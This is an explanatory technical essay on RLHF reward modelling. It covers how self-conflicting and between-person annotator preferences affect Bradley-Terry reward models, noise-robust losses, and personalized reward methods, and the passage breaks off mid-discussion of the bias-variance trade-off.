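# Self-conflicting preferences in human feedback: why they make reward models hard to learn, and whether personalization helps

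## How comparisons become a reward model, and what it means for preferences to conflict

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers use it where no test for a good response exists. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that no such check settles which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. People can still say which one they prefer, and RLHF turns their answers into a training signal.

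The usual procedure has three stages, described by Raheja and Pochhi (2026) in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. First, developers fine-tune the language model on good example responses. Second, they show people, called annotators, two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many of these pairwise comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any response a score that should predict how much people would prefer it. Third, they train the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. They include the penalty because the score only approximates what people want, and past a certain point further training raises the score while real quality falls. Newer models also learn from rewards that a program can verify, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*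 that human preference data remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

Annotators often compare responses on a graded scale, such as five points from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, or eight points with no tie. According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces the answer to two labels, chosen and rejected, before training, so the labels don't record how strong each preference was.

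### The Bradley-Terry model

The rule that links choices to scores dates from 1952 and carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write x for the prompt and r(x, A) for the score of response A. The probability that someone chooses A over B is then

P(A over B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance of choosing A. If people choose A 75% of the time, the odds are three to one, and the score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln 3 ≈ 1.10. At 90%, the odds are nine to one and the gap is about 2.20. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

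To fit the scores, developers minimize a loss over all recorded comparisons. For one comparison it is

loss = −ln σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ),

which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores below. Take four judgments of the same pair, three for A and one for B. With a gap of 1.10, the loss is 0.29 on each of the three and 1.39 on the fourth, a mean of 0.56. With no gap the mean is 0.69. With a gap of 3 the three majority judgments cost almost nothing, but the fourth costs 3.05 and the mean climbs to 0.80. The best fit is therefore 1.10, and even there the loss stays well above zero. Contradictory labels leave a remainder that no choice of scores can remove.

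The formula also constrains predictions across pairs. If people choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the two score gaps add up to 2.20, and the model must predict that they choose A over C 90% of the time. Raheja and Pochhi say this assumes that choices depend only on differences in score and that preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will very probably prefer A to C. They add that both assumptions fail in practice. Lambert traces the justification for a single score to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947, which shows that one utility function can represent preferences that obey a few axioms, including transitivity. He judges that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF. He does not report how often they are violated, which matters a great deal because a model can still work despite many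 small violations of its assumptions.

A more basic limit is that the formula includes the prompt and the response but not the annotator. Suppose again that 75% of the judgments favour A. One annotator might waver and pick A three times in four, or three annotators might always pick A while a fourth always picks B. The fitted gap is 1.10 in both cases, even though each of the four annotators is consistent.

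### Ways for one person to contradict themselves

A person is in self-conflict when their judgments cannot all follow from one fixed ranking of the responses. The simplest case is a reversed answer on a repeated pair, such as preferring response A on Monday and response B on Thursday when nothing has changed in between. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, reports that ten participants who judged the same pairs again after three days preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Scores on a single response can also change. In PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale on three occasions.

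A preference cycle needs at least three responses. For example, an annotator might prefer A to B because A is friendlier, B to C because B is shorter, and C to A because C contains a fact that A lacks. Each choice is reasonable, but no set of three scores can match all of them. *REBEL* (2024), a paper on a training algorithm for language models, lists judging different pairs on different features as one of two known sources of cycles. The Bradley-Terry model can account for reversed answers with probabilities below 100%, as in the worked example, but a cycle that persists over many repetitions contradicts the model's formula.

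Sometimes an annotator's ratings contradict their choices. An annotator scores A at 5 out of 7 and B at 4, then picks B when comparing the two directly. Psychologists have known about such preference reversals since the early 1970s. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found the same pattern in judgments of language-model responses and traced part of it to a shift in criteria. In one comparison, annotators rated the denser response higher but chose the more accurate one. The researchers collected ratings and choices independently, so some of the mismatch may come from different annotators disagreeing rather than individuals contradicting themselves. A reward model fitted only to choices can't capture this kind of conflict because its training data doesn't include the ratings.

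Wording and order can also change a judgment. In the textbook medical example, people choose differently depending on whether they read about a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate, even though the two are equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues found a similar effect in PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different technical wording. Order can have this effect when someone picks the response on the left, then picks the left one again after the experimenter swaps the two.

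Preferences can also change with topic. A user may want two sentences on how long to boil an egg and two pages on a worrying blood test. This isn't a self-conflict if the ranking takes the prompt into account, as the Bradley-Terry score does. It becomes a problem when a system reduces the user to "likes short answers", or when the prompt leaves out a circumstance that matters, such as the user being in a hurry or frightened. *PairPref* (2026) is a benchmark of cases where a stated preference applies in one situation and not in another. In its validation study, two annotators independently judged whether the preference applied in each of 400 situations, and they agreed on 99.25% of them. So people can tell quite reliably when a preference applies, at least in situations written for the purpose. Preferences that change with the situation may follow a pattern, unlike reversed answers to the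 same comparison, which look random.

These conflicts occur within one person, whereas between-person disagreement means that different people choose differently on the same comparison, though each may be perfectly consistent. Pooling their data can make this disagreement look like self-conflict. If one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preference is cyclic even though each annotator's ranking is consistent. *REBEL* names this as the other source of cycles. Ambiguous instructions can cause a milder confusion. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, they will keep disagreeing, even though both would pass a test of individual consistency.

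Telling the two apart requires asking the same person the same question more than once, and most preference datasets do not do this. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms for their study because more widely used datasets seldom have the same person rate the same output twice. A few newer projects include repeats by design. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which collects people's preferences about what a household robot should do in a given scene, repeats a fixed set of 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for every participant. It then weights each person's answers by how consistent they were on the repeats, in order to reduce noise while keeping real differences of taste.

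### The caption and its two readings

The claim that self-conflict makes preferences hard to learn, and that personalization helps, comes from the caption of the opening figure in *When Personalization Meets Reality* (first posted February 2025), which compares eight methods of fitting reward models to individual users. Dong, Hu and colleagues write there that conventional systems treat preference data as homogeneous, yet preferences have an "inherent self-conflicting nature" and are therefore "difficult and unstable to learn". They add that a personalized system can capture each user's own distribution of preferences.

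The caption doesn't make clear whether preferences conflict between users or within each user. In the first case, the pooled data contain both "A over B" and "B over A" because users differ. In the second, each user's own choices conflict, regardless of what anyone else chose. The words "inherent" and "self-conflicting" suggest the second reading, but nearly everything else about the figure suggests the first.

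Consider the data in it. The figure plots the responses that three users prefer, with each response reduced to a point on a plane, and the users come from PersonalLLM, a benchmark in which the users are simulations. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, took ten existing reward models and defined a user as a set of weights on them, so that user i scores a response y to prompt x at

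Rⁱ(x, y) = w₁·RM₁(x, y) + w₂·RM₂(x, y) + … + w₁₀·RM₁₀(x, y).

Suppose each user scores a response by taking a weighted sum of the scores from two reward models. The first model scores response A at 2 and response B at 1, and the second scores A at 0 and B at 3. A user with weights 0.8 and 0.2 gives A 1.6 and B 1.4, and so prefers A. A user with weights 0.2 and 0.8 gives A 0.4 and B 2.6, and so prefers B. Each user's scores for a given prompt are fixed, so a user cannot reverse a preference or form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

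Dong and colleagues use eight of these simulated users, who often disagree with each other but, by construction, never contradict themselves. They report that at least one user departs from the rest on 87% of the comparisons, while each user has a perfect consistency score of 1.

The paper also defines "inter-personal disagreement" and "intra-personal consistency" as separate properties of a dataset, and treats disagreement as the reason to personalize. It does take seriously the possibility that one person's preferences conflict, citing survey research on unstable opinions and supposing that human consistency is probably no higher than 0.9 on the usual reliability scale. The one dataset with human annotators, a collection of judgments on summaries of Reddit posts, has a question mark for its consistency entry because consistency couldn't be calculated without repeated annotations. The paper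 acknowledges that simulated users may not capture how much real preferences depend on context.

So the figure supports the pooled reading but not the other one. The claim "difficult and unstable to learn" needs other evidence, because a scatter plot of preferred responses doesn't show a training run.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, has since stated the pooled reading more fully. It argues that aggregation forces a reward model to average over contradictory signals, so the model cannot distinguish a pair on which all annotators agree from one on which they split evenly. That last claim is too strong for a Bradley-Terry model fitted to every individual judgment, because an even split gives a reward gap near zero and unanimity gives a large one. The claim does hold for the common shortcut of taking a majority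 vote first and training on the winner, which Dong and colleagues describe as standard practice. Votes of five to three and eight to nil then produce the same label.

Whether personalization helps depends on whether the conflict lies between users or within them. Personalization replaces the score r(x, y) with r(x, y, u), where u stands for the user. If users disagree with each other, this removes the conflict, since each person's choices are fit with their own score. If a user contradicts themselves, the contradiction remains in that user's personal score. Personalization methods tend to rule out this second case by assumption. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), for example, assumes that each individual follows the standard Bradley-Terry model, which allows a person's choices to vary only at random. Ghafouri and colleagues want the field to establish that annotators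 have stable preferences before personalizing to them.

There are three views of why preferences conflict. The first is that each person has a stable preference and that contradictions are random error around it. The second is that the conflict is between people, so a reward model given the judge's identity will mostly avoid it. The third is that one person's preferences may be truly inconsistent and fit no single score. These views differ on how often people contradict themselves, what contradictory labels do to a reward model, how much it helps to know the person, and how much it helps to know the situation.

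## The first view: inconsistency is random error around a stable preference

On the first view, a person places a stable value on each response, and every judgment adds some random error to that value. When they compare responses A and B, they sense A's value, v(A), plus an error, and B's value, v(B), plus a separate error. They choose the response with the larger total. If the two values are close, the errors can easily reverse the choice, so a person may pick A on Monday and B on Thursday without having changed their mind. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this account of comparisons in 1927, and models of this kind are now called random utility models.

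Thurstone assumed normally distributed errors. If the errors instead follow the slightly skewed Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing A is exactly σ( v(A) − v(B) ). This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the person's values in place of the reward model's scores. The standard training loss therefore already allows for people who contradict themselves.

This view allows for a lot of contradiction. If a person chooses A over B 75% of the time and their errors are independent, their answers to the same question asked twice will match with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. At a choice probability of 90%, they match 82% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reported 68.0% agreement after three days, which is what a choice probability of 80% on every pair would give. Random error can also produce cycles. If someone finds three responses equally good and judges each pair once,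 their answers will form a cycle one time in four.

Reversals are even useful, because they fix the size of the score gap between A and B. If a person always chose A, the data would show only that A ranks above B, and the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, with no best value. Raheja and Pochhi describe a practical version of this problem in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO tends to overfit when preferences are deterministic.

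Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that annotations always reflect real preferences, but they accept part of this view. They say an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference of known size, and that training on it can be defensible. They also expect disagreement to be mostly random error when annotators understand the task the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that doesn't distort their answers. They think many tasks with a clearly better response meet these conditions.

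### What flipped labels do to the data

Besides the error of wavering over a close pair, people can slip on any pair, for example by misclicking or losing attention for a moment. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) models these slips as random flips. With probability e, the flip rate, the dataset records the opposite of the choice that the person's preference produced.

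Let p be the probability that the person chooses A before any flip. The dataset records A if they choose A and no flip occurs, or if they choose B and a flip does occur. The recorded probability is therefore

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p).

Subtracting one half from both sides and collecting terms gives

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2).

As long as e is below one half, q and p fall on the same side of one half, so the recorded majority still favours the right response. The margin shrinks to 1 − 2e times its original size. At e = 1/2 the labels carry no information, and above that the recorded majority favours the wrong response.

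If p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, then q = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the fitted score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The table shows the same pair at other flip rates.

| Flip rate e | Recorded share for A | Fitted score gap | Data needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 58% | 0.32 | 25 |

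The last column follows from sampling error. With n judgments of a close pair, the recorded share typically differs from its true value by about 1/(2√n). Flips multiply the margin by 1 − 2e, so the sampling error must shrink by the same factor, which takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many judgments. For e = 0.2, this is 1/0.36, or about 2.8 times as many. The multiple is higher for lopsided pairs, but these need few judgments to begin with. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound that depends on n and e in the same way, for a simplified language model with d parameters. The model's reward falls short of the best possible model's by at most of the order of √(d/n) / (1 − 2e).

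Flips also affect the data in a way that ordinary wavering doesn't. With e = 0.2, no recorded share can exceed 80%, however obvious the better response is. Suppose a person chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, they choose A over C 98.8% of the time. After flips, the recorded shares are 74% for each of the first two pairs and 79% for A over C. But a Bradley-Terry model that fits the two 74% shares predicts 89% for A over C, so the recorded labels don't follow the formula even though the person's choices do.

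The flip rate of a typical dataset is uncertain. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on noise-tolerant training, and *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) both cite earlier work that puts noise at 20% to 40% of preference labels. If all of that were random flips, developers would need between 2.8 and 25 times as much data. But *RE-PO* describes the affected pairs as "corrupted or inconsistent", which could also include pairs on which consistent people disagree with each other.

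### Remedies that assume a stable preference

The simplest remedy is to collect several labels for each pair and take the majority. If one label in five is wrong, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time and a majority of five 5.8%. This helps when the preference is clear, but on a close pair it's better to train on every label than on the majority vote. Developers can't work out the flip rate e from repeats of one pair, since a recorded share of 74% could come from p = 0.9 with e = 0.2 or from p = 0.74 with no flips. They can estimate e by including some pairs with an obvious answer, where nearly every mistake is a slip.

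Label smoothing changes the loss instead. Write L(A over B) for the Bradley-Terry loss when the recorded choice is A, and L(B over A) for the loss when it is B. For a recorded choice of A, the smoothed loss is

(1 − e) · L(A over B) + e · L(B over A).

This stops the gap from growing without limit on a pair with one label. With e = 0.2, the best gap for such a pair is ln 4, or 1.39. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object that smoothing is biased. In the running example, flips have already lowered the recorded share to 74%. Smoothing mixes in the flips a second time, which makes the model underconfident. It fits a share of 64.4% and a gap of 0.59, while the true gap is 2.20.

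Their own loss subtracts the second term and rescales:

[ (1 − e) · L(A over B) − e · L(B over A) ] / (1 − 2e).

Averaged over random flips, this weighted loss equals the loss on clean labels. With a flip rate of e = 0.2, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. Applying them to the recorded shares of 74% and 26% gives 1.33 × 0.74 − 0.33 × 0.26 = 0.90, which is the original probability and corresponds to the original gap of 2.20.

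The correction has two weaknesses. Developers must know the flip rate, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues treat as known in their theory and tune by cross-validation in practice. The negative weight is also risky when each pair has a single label, because a model flexible enough to fit every pair separately can lower the corrected loss without limit by widening the gap between the two responses' scores. The correction therefore depends on the model treating similar pairs alike, so that errors on one cancel errors on another.

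Ray Chowdhury and colleagues added random noise to the labels in two datasets, one of film-review sentiment and the other Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. They report that their corrected loss outperformed plain DPO and label smoothing on both, which shows that the correction works when the errors really are random. Cao and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, compared the losses on two datasets without adding noise. They used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares a system's answers with reference answers. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate was 40.8% for plain DPO, 41.3% for label smoothing and 37.3% for the corrected loss.

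A further remedy drops the assumption that everyone makes errors at the same rate. Cao and colleagues give each annotator k a reliability η, the probability that a label from k is correct. Their procedure, which descends from a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene for combining unreliable observers, alternates between two steps. First it estimates how likely each label is to be correct. If the current model gives the recorded choice a probability p, the estimate is

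w = pη / ( pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) ).

For an annotator with η = 0.8, w is 0.97 when the model assigns their choice a probability of 90%, and 0.31 when that probability is 10%. The second step retrains the model with weight w on the recorded choice and 1 − w on the opposite one, then sets each annotator's η to the average w of their labels. An unexpected label from an unreliable annotator therefore counts mostly for the other response.

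On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 human annotators, this procedure raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral-7B-Instruct. Cao and colleagues also prove that the procedure recovers true reliabilities if the model's probabilities are already perfectly calibrated. They acknowledge that with a badly misaligned starting model, the procedure could treat the wrong labels as reliable.

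### Reliability-weighted training and what it measures

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea by giving each annotator a table of nine probabilities, one for each combination of true answer (A, tie or B) and recorded answer. The table can represent someone who leans toward the first response or who calls too many ties. As in Cao and colleagues' method, an alternating procedure estimates the tables and the true answers together. An annotator's reliability is the probability of recording the correct answer, averaged over the three possible true answers.

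The method then uses the true answers as training labels and drops any comparison it classes as a tie. It weights the rest by how strongly the reliable annotators agree, multiplying each comparison's loss by a rescaled agreement score. With four equally reliable annotators, the score before rescaling is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.19 for three to one and 0 for two to two.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons from MultiPref and 11,824 from HelpSteer2, using only helpfulness judgments. The baselines counted every annotator's vote equally. On MultiPref with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.55% to 38.30%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder queries, from 43.70% to 46.60%. Across two datasets, two models and three training methods, 32 of 36 scores rose. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant,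 and ten of those came from SimPO, a variant of DPO that did very badly on HelpSteer2 without the weighting.

Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing better labels and discarding close calls. Removing the agreement weights lowered Huang and colleagues' DPO score only from 38.30% to 37.48%, while removing the reliability estimates lowered it to 35.77%, about the same as plain DPO. The estimates also raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, which dropped about another sixth of the dataset from training, beyond what the baseline already excluded. To check whether filtering alone explained the gain, they tried removing annotations that annotators had marked as unsure, which gave a score of 36.08%. But that filter removed only 4% of annotations, so it's a weak test of dropping many more close calls. Under random utility, another option is to keep the close calls and train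 on all four votes as separate labels.

A bigger problem with using the study as evidence about self-conflict is that its "reliability" measures agreement between people, because no annotator's score depends on judging the same pair twice. Suppose three annotators like detailed answers and a fourth always prefers short ones. The fourth might give identical answers every time and still get a low reliability score, since the method compares each annotator with an answer inferred from the whole group. Huang and colleagues say that the inferred answer is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose one correct answer, but the method still reduces the influence of people who depart from it.

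The HelpSteer2 dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list of annotations as a stand-in for a person. The six positions received reliabilities from 0.479 to 0.699, and scores mostly improved. Because the positions are only stand-ins, these reliabilities don't measure any individual's consistency. The gains show that it helps to treat contested comparisons with less confidence, which would be true whether annotators disagreed because of slips or differences in taste.

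### What the errors have to be like

The flip-rate formula holds only if errors are independent, symmetric and unrelated to the content of the responses.

Repeated labels are useful only if their errors are independent. An annotator who misunderstands the instructions makes the same mistake each time and so looks reliable. An annotator who remembers their earlier answer and repeats it also looks reliable.

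Asymmetric errors can reverse the recorded preference even when both error rates are well below one half. If annotators prefer a short response A to a long response B 60% of the time, but 30% of choices for A flip to B and only 5% of choices for B flip to A, the dataset records A in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 44% of cases. More data would only make the model more confident in the wrong answer. Randomizing which response appears on the left protects against a bias toward one side of the screen, but not against a bias toward longer responses.

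When the flip rate varies with content, the recorded gaps are no longer comparable. If the rate is 5% for short responses and 35% for long ones, the same true gap of 2.20 is recorded as 1.82 between two short responses and 0.49 between two long ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls it unrealistic to assume that errors are unrelated to the text, since long or difficult text demands more of annotators.

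There are also reasons to doubt the other conditions. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in their two datasets leans in particular directions. They also note that random utility models don't separate a weak preference from a non-attitude, which is an answer from someone who has no preference on the matter, or from variation that follows surface wording or the order of presentation, which a reward model shouldn't learn. Agreement rates alone don't distinguish these cases. Someone who picks their preferred option 80% of the time on every pair agrees with themselves 68% of the time, and so does someone who is certain about 36% of pairs and tosses a coin for the rest.

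Defenders of the first view can reply that these are faults of a crude noise model. Xu and colleagues replace the single flip rate with a separate rate for each comparison, which they predict from the length of the responses, how improbable the text is under the language model, and the current score gap. They begin training with a warm-up, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they fit noisy labels, and then alternate between updating the flip model and the language model. If the estimated flip rate for a comparison exceeds one half, training can push the language model toward the response that the annotator rejected.

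This handles errors that are more common on some pairs than others, but not errors that favour one kind of response, because Xu and colleagues built every predictor to stay the same when the two responses swap places. For example, their model can represent more flips on pairs of long responses, but not flips toward the longer response. Huang and colleagues' tables do allow asymmetry, but only between the labels A, B and tie, regardless of what the responses contain. A model could combine pair-dependent error rates with asymmetry and add a term for length, so this limitation doesn't refute the first view.

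But a more flexible noise model makes it harder to tell noise from preference. If people choose the longer response 74% of the time, they may like length, or they may like substance and mistake length for it. A flexible score and a flexible flip rate can each explain those choices. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that noise usually comes from outside the person's judgment, through distraction or tampering. To test that assumption, researchers need more than one choice per pair. They can ask the same person to judge the pair again, with the responses swapped or with more time to read, and see whether the choice changes.

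## The second view: the conflict lies between people, so the model should know who is judging

On the second view, most of the apparent self-conflict in preference data comes from pooling people with different tastes. Each person's preferences are fairly steady, but a pooled reward model gives a response only one score, even when people value it differently. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, give the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A single model trained on both users' preferences gives the two answers about the same score and satisfies neither user. A model that takes the user as an input has an easier task, because it only has to match one person's taste at a time.

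Suppose two users each judge responses A and B many times. One picks A 90% of the time and the other picks it 10% of the time. Half of the pooled judgments favour A, so a shared model fits a score gap of zero and predicts choices with 50% accuracy. Personalized models fit a gap of 2.20 for one user and −2.20 for the other, and predict each user's choices with 90% accuracy. The mean loss falls from 0.69 to 0.33.

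Now suppose both users pick A 70% of the time. The pooled gap is ln(7/3), or 0.85, and the best strategy is to always predict A, which is right 70% of the time. Personalized models fit the same gap for each user and have the same accuracy. Knowing who is judging doesn't improve the predictions, even though both users often contradict themselves.

Writing p_u for the probability that user u picks A, and p for the average of p_u over users, the variance of the pooled labels splits into two parts:

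p(1 − p) = average of p_u(1 − p_u) + variance of p_u across users.

Suppose two users compare the same two responses equally often, and p_u is the probability that user u picks A. If one user picks A 90% of the time and the other 10%, the variance of their pooled labels is 0.25, of which 0.09 is the average of p_u(1 − p_u) and 0.16 is the variance of p_u across users. If both pick A 70% of the time, the variance is 0.21, and none of it comes from differences between users. Personalization can remove the variance across users, but not the average of p_u(1 − p_u), which comes from each person's own inconsistency.

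Personalization doesn't always improve accuracy, even when users really differ. If one user picks A 90% of the time and the other 60%, the pooled model and the personalized models all predict A for both users and are right 75% of the time. The personalized models have a lower loss, 0.50 against 0.56, because they give A a probability of 90% for one user and 60% for the other, while the pooled model gives it 75% for both. Accuracy rises only on pairs where a user's usual choice differs from the pooled prediction.

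### What pooling does to different tastes

Pooling hurts small groups most. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) proves that a sufficiently flexible pooled model predicts the share of all votes each response in a pair receives, and that with two groups this prediction is further from the smaller group's preferences. If 80% of users pick A 90% of the time and the other 20% pick it 10% of the time, the pooled share is 74%, which is 16 points from the majority's rate and 64 from the minority's. The reward model's prediction still reflects the 74% share, but a language model trained to score well will move toward A for everyone.

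A flip rate of 20% also turned a 90% preference into a recorded share of 74%, by the same arithmetic. A developer who mistakes the minority's choices for slips and corrects for them will estimate a 90% preference for A and remove the minority's preferences from the model.

Pooled choices can also violate the Bradley-Terry formula even when every user obeys it. Suppose all users score A above B by 2.20, but half score B above C by 2.20 and the other half score C above B by 2.20. The pooled shares are 90% for A over B, 50% for B over C and 74% for A over C. Any single set of scores that matches the first two shares must predict 90% for A over C. With some other mixtures of users, the majority preferences form a cycle, as they did for the three consistent annotators in the earlier example. This is the best argument for calling the personalized target simpler, because each user's choices fit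 their own set of scores exactly, while no single set fits the pooled choices.

Pooling users' votes can favour a different response than averaging their scores. Suppose two users score response A above response B by 1.5 and a third scores B above A by 4. The first two each pick A 82% of the time and the third picks it 2% of the time, so A gets 55% of the pooled votes, although the average score favours B by 0.33. The votes understate the third user's strong preference because a probability can't go below zero. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that no method can learn the average score from anonymous preferences, and that DPO on pooled data instead agrees with the Borda count, which ranks a response by how often it beats the alternatives. It is debatable whether the average score is the better goal, since it treats a point on one user's scale as equal to a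 point on another's.

### How a model can take the user into account

The most direct method is to train a separate reward model, r_u(x, y), for each user u on that user's comparisons alone. This can represent any difference between users, but it can't use one user's comparisons to improve predictions for another, and it can't score responses for a new user who hasn't made any comparisons.

Developers can share one model among users by putting a label such as "User 17" in front of each prompt. They train with the usual loss, and the network can learn to respond differently to each label. An arbitrary label gives the model no information about a new user. A description, such as the user's age or stated preferences, can generalize to new people, but only as far as it predicts their taste. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) object in *LoRe* that preferences often don't match categories such as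 demographics or personality types.

Li and colleagues replace the written label with a learned embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the model. User u's embedding is

e_u = e_0 + o_u,

where e_0 is common to everyone and o_u is the user's own offset. A language model already turns each piece of text into an embedding, and Li and colleagues place e_u in front of these as if it were an extra word. They also describe a version in which the score is the inner product of e_u with the model's internal representation of the prompt and response. Training minimizes a mixture of two losses on each comparison,

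α · L(scores using e_u) + (1 − α) · L(scores using e_0),

where L is the Bradley-Terry loss. The term with e_0 ignores who made the choice, so it teaches the model what people have in common. It also provides a sensible score for new users, who get e_0 alone. At α = 1 the model trains only on user-specific scores, and at α = 0 training ignores the users' identities.

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modeling, assumes that people's tastes are different mixtures of a few shared ones. The model learns B reward functions, R₁ to R_B, and each user's score is a weighted sum of them:

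r_u(x, y) = w_u1·R₁(x, y) + … + w_uB·R_B(x, y).

The weights are nonnegative and add up to one. Bose and colleagues learn the reward functions and everyone's weights together, averaging the loss within each user first so that people with many comparisons don't dominate. For a new user, they freeze the reward functions and fit only the weights. With five reward functions, they estimate four free numbers from that user's comparisons. Because no weight can be negative, a user who likes length and a user who likes brevity need separate reward functions.

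A LoRe model with ten functions could in principle match PersonalLLM's simulated users exactly, because those users' scores are also weighted sums. Human tastes may not have this form, so success on PersonalLLM is weaker evidence about people than it may seem.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced variational preference learning, which treats the user's taste as a hidden variable z. A network called an encoder infers z from a few of the user's comparisons, and the reward model scores responses as r(x, y, z). Training adds noise to z, which Bose and colleagues explain makes the reward model learn sensible scores across the whole range of z, including values that belong to no training user. The encoder can then infer z for a new user from some comparisons, without retraining. Lee and colleagues warn that when each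 user gives little feedback, the method can suffer posterior collapse, in which the encoder's output barely depends on the user and the model behaves much like a pooled one.

Group preference optimization, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2023, also infers taste from examples, but without a separate hidden variable. A small transformer takes several responses with a group's preference scores for them and predicts the group's scores for new responses. It is trained on many groups so that it learns to generalize from a few examples. At deployment, it takes a new group's examples as input, and its weights stay fixed. A "group" can be a country's survey respondents or a single user.

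### Modelling uncertainty about the user

These methods usually settle on one estimate of a user's taste, however thin the evidence. Lee and colleagues' method, variational reward factorization (VRF), keeps LoRe's weighted sum but represents the user as a normal distribution with a mean and a variance in each of several dimensions. An encoder turns every comparison i from the user into its own estimate, with mean μ_i and variance s_i². VRF combines them, in each dimension, as

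μ_u = Σ(μ_i / s_i²) / Σ(1 / s_i²), and s_u² = 1 / Σ(1 / s_i²).

Comparisons with smaller variances get more weight. If one comparison has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 3 and variance 0.5, the combined mean is 2.33 and the combined variance is 0.33.

Each shared reward function also has a normal distribution in the same space. VRF measures how far the user's distribution is from each of these, in both mean and spread, and gives more weight to the reward functions whose distributions are closer.

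The training loss then takes account of how much the reward functions disagree. Write Δ_k for the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses under function k, m for the weighted average of these gaps and v for their weighted variance. VRF replaces the usual loss with

−ln σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) ).

Suppose two reward functions give gaps of 3 and −1. For a user with equal weights, m = 1 and v = 4, so the adjusted gap is 0.62 and the predicted probability is 65%, compared with 73% without the adjustment. For a user with all their weight on the first function, v = 0 and the gap of 3 needs no adjustment. The loss therefore constrains the model less when a user's weight is spread over functions that disagree.

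Lee and colleagues intend the method to express more uncertainty about a user whose choices spread over several styles than about one who sticks to a single style. But the variance s_u² doesn't measure self-conflict. Two comparisons with variance 1 each produce a combined variance of 0.5, whether they point to 1 and −1 or both point to 1. The encoder computes each s_i² from one comparison alone, so s_i² can't reflect a conflict between two comparisons. Conflict can still matter indirectly, because it moves the user's mean to a point between the reward functions and spreads the weights. But this doesn't distinguish a user who likes a steady blend of two styles from one who switches between them.

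### Fewer comparisons per person

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes personalization as a trade-off between bias and variance. A pooled model has plenty of data but is biased, meaning it is systematically wrong about anyone who differs from the average. A personal model can avoid this bias, but it learns from few comparisons, so its estimates have high variance, meaning they depend heavily on chance.

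For a simple example, suppose a developer wants to estimate how often a user prefers the longer of two responses, and the true figure is close to one half. An estimate from n of the user's own comparisons has an average squared error of about 1/(4n). The average over a large population has almost no sampling error but misses by d, the distance between this user and the average. The personal estimate is better when

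n > 1/(4d²).

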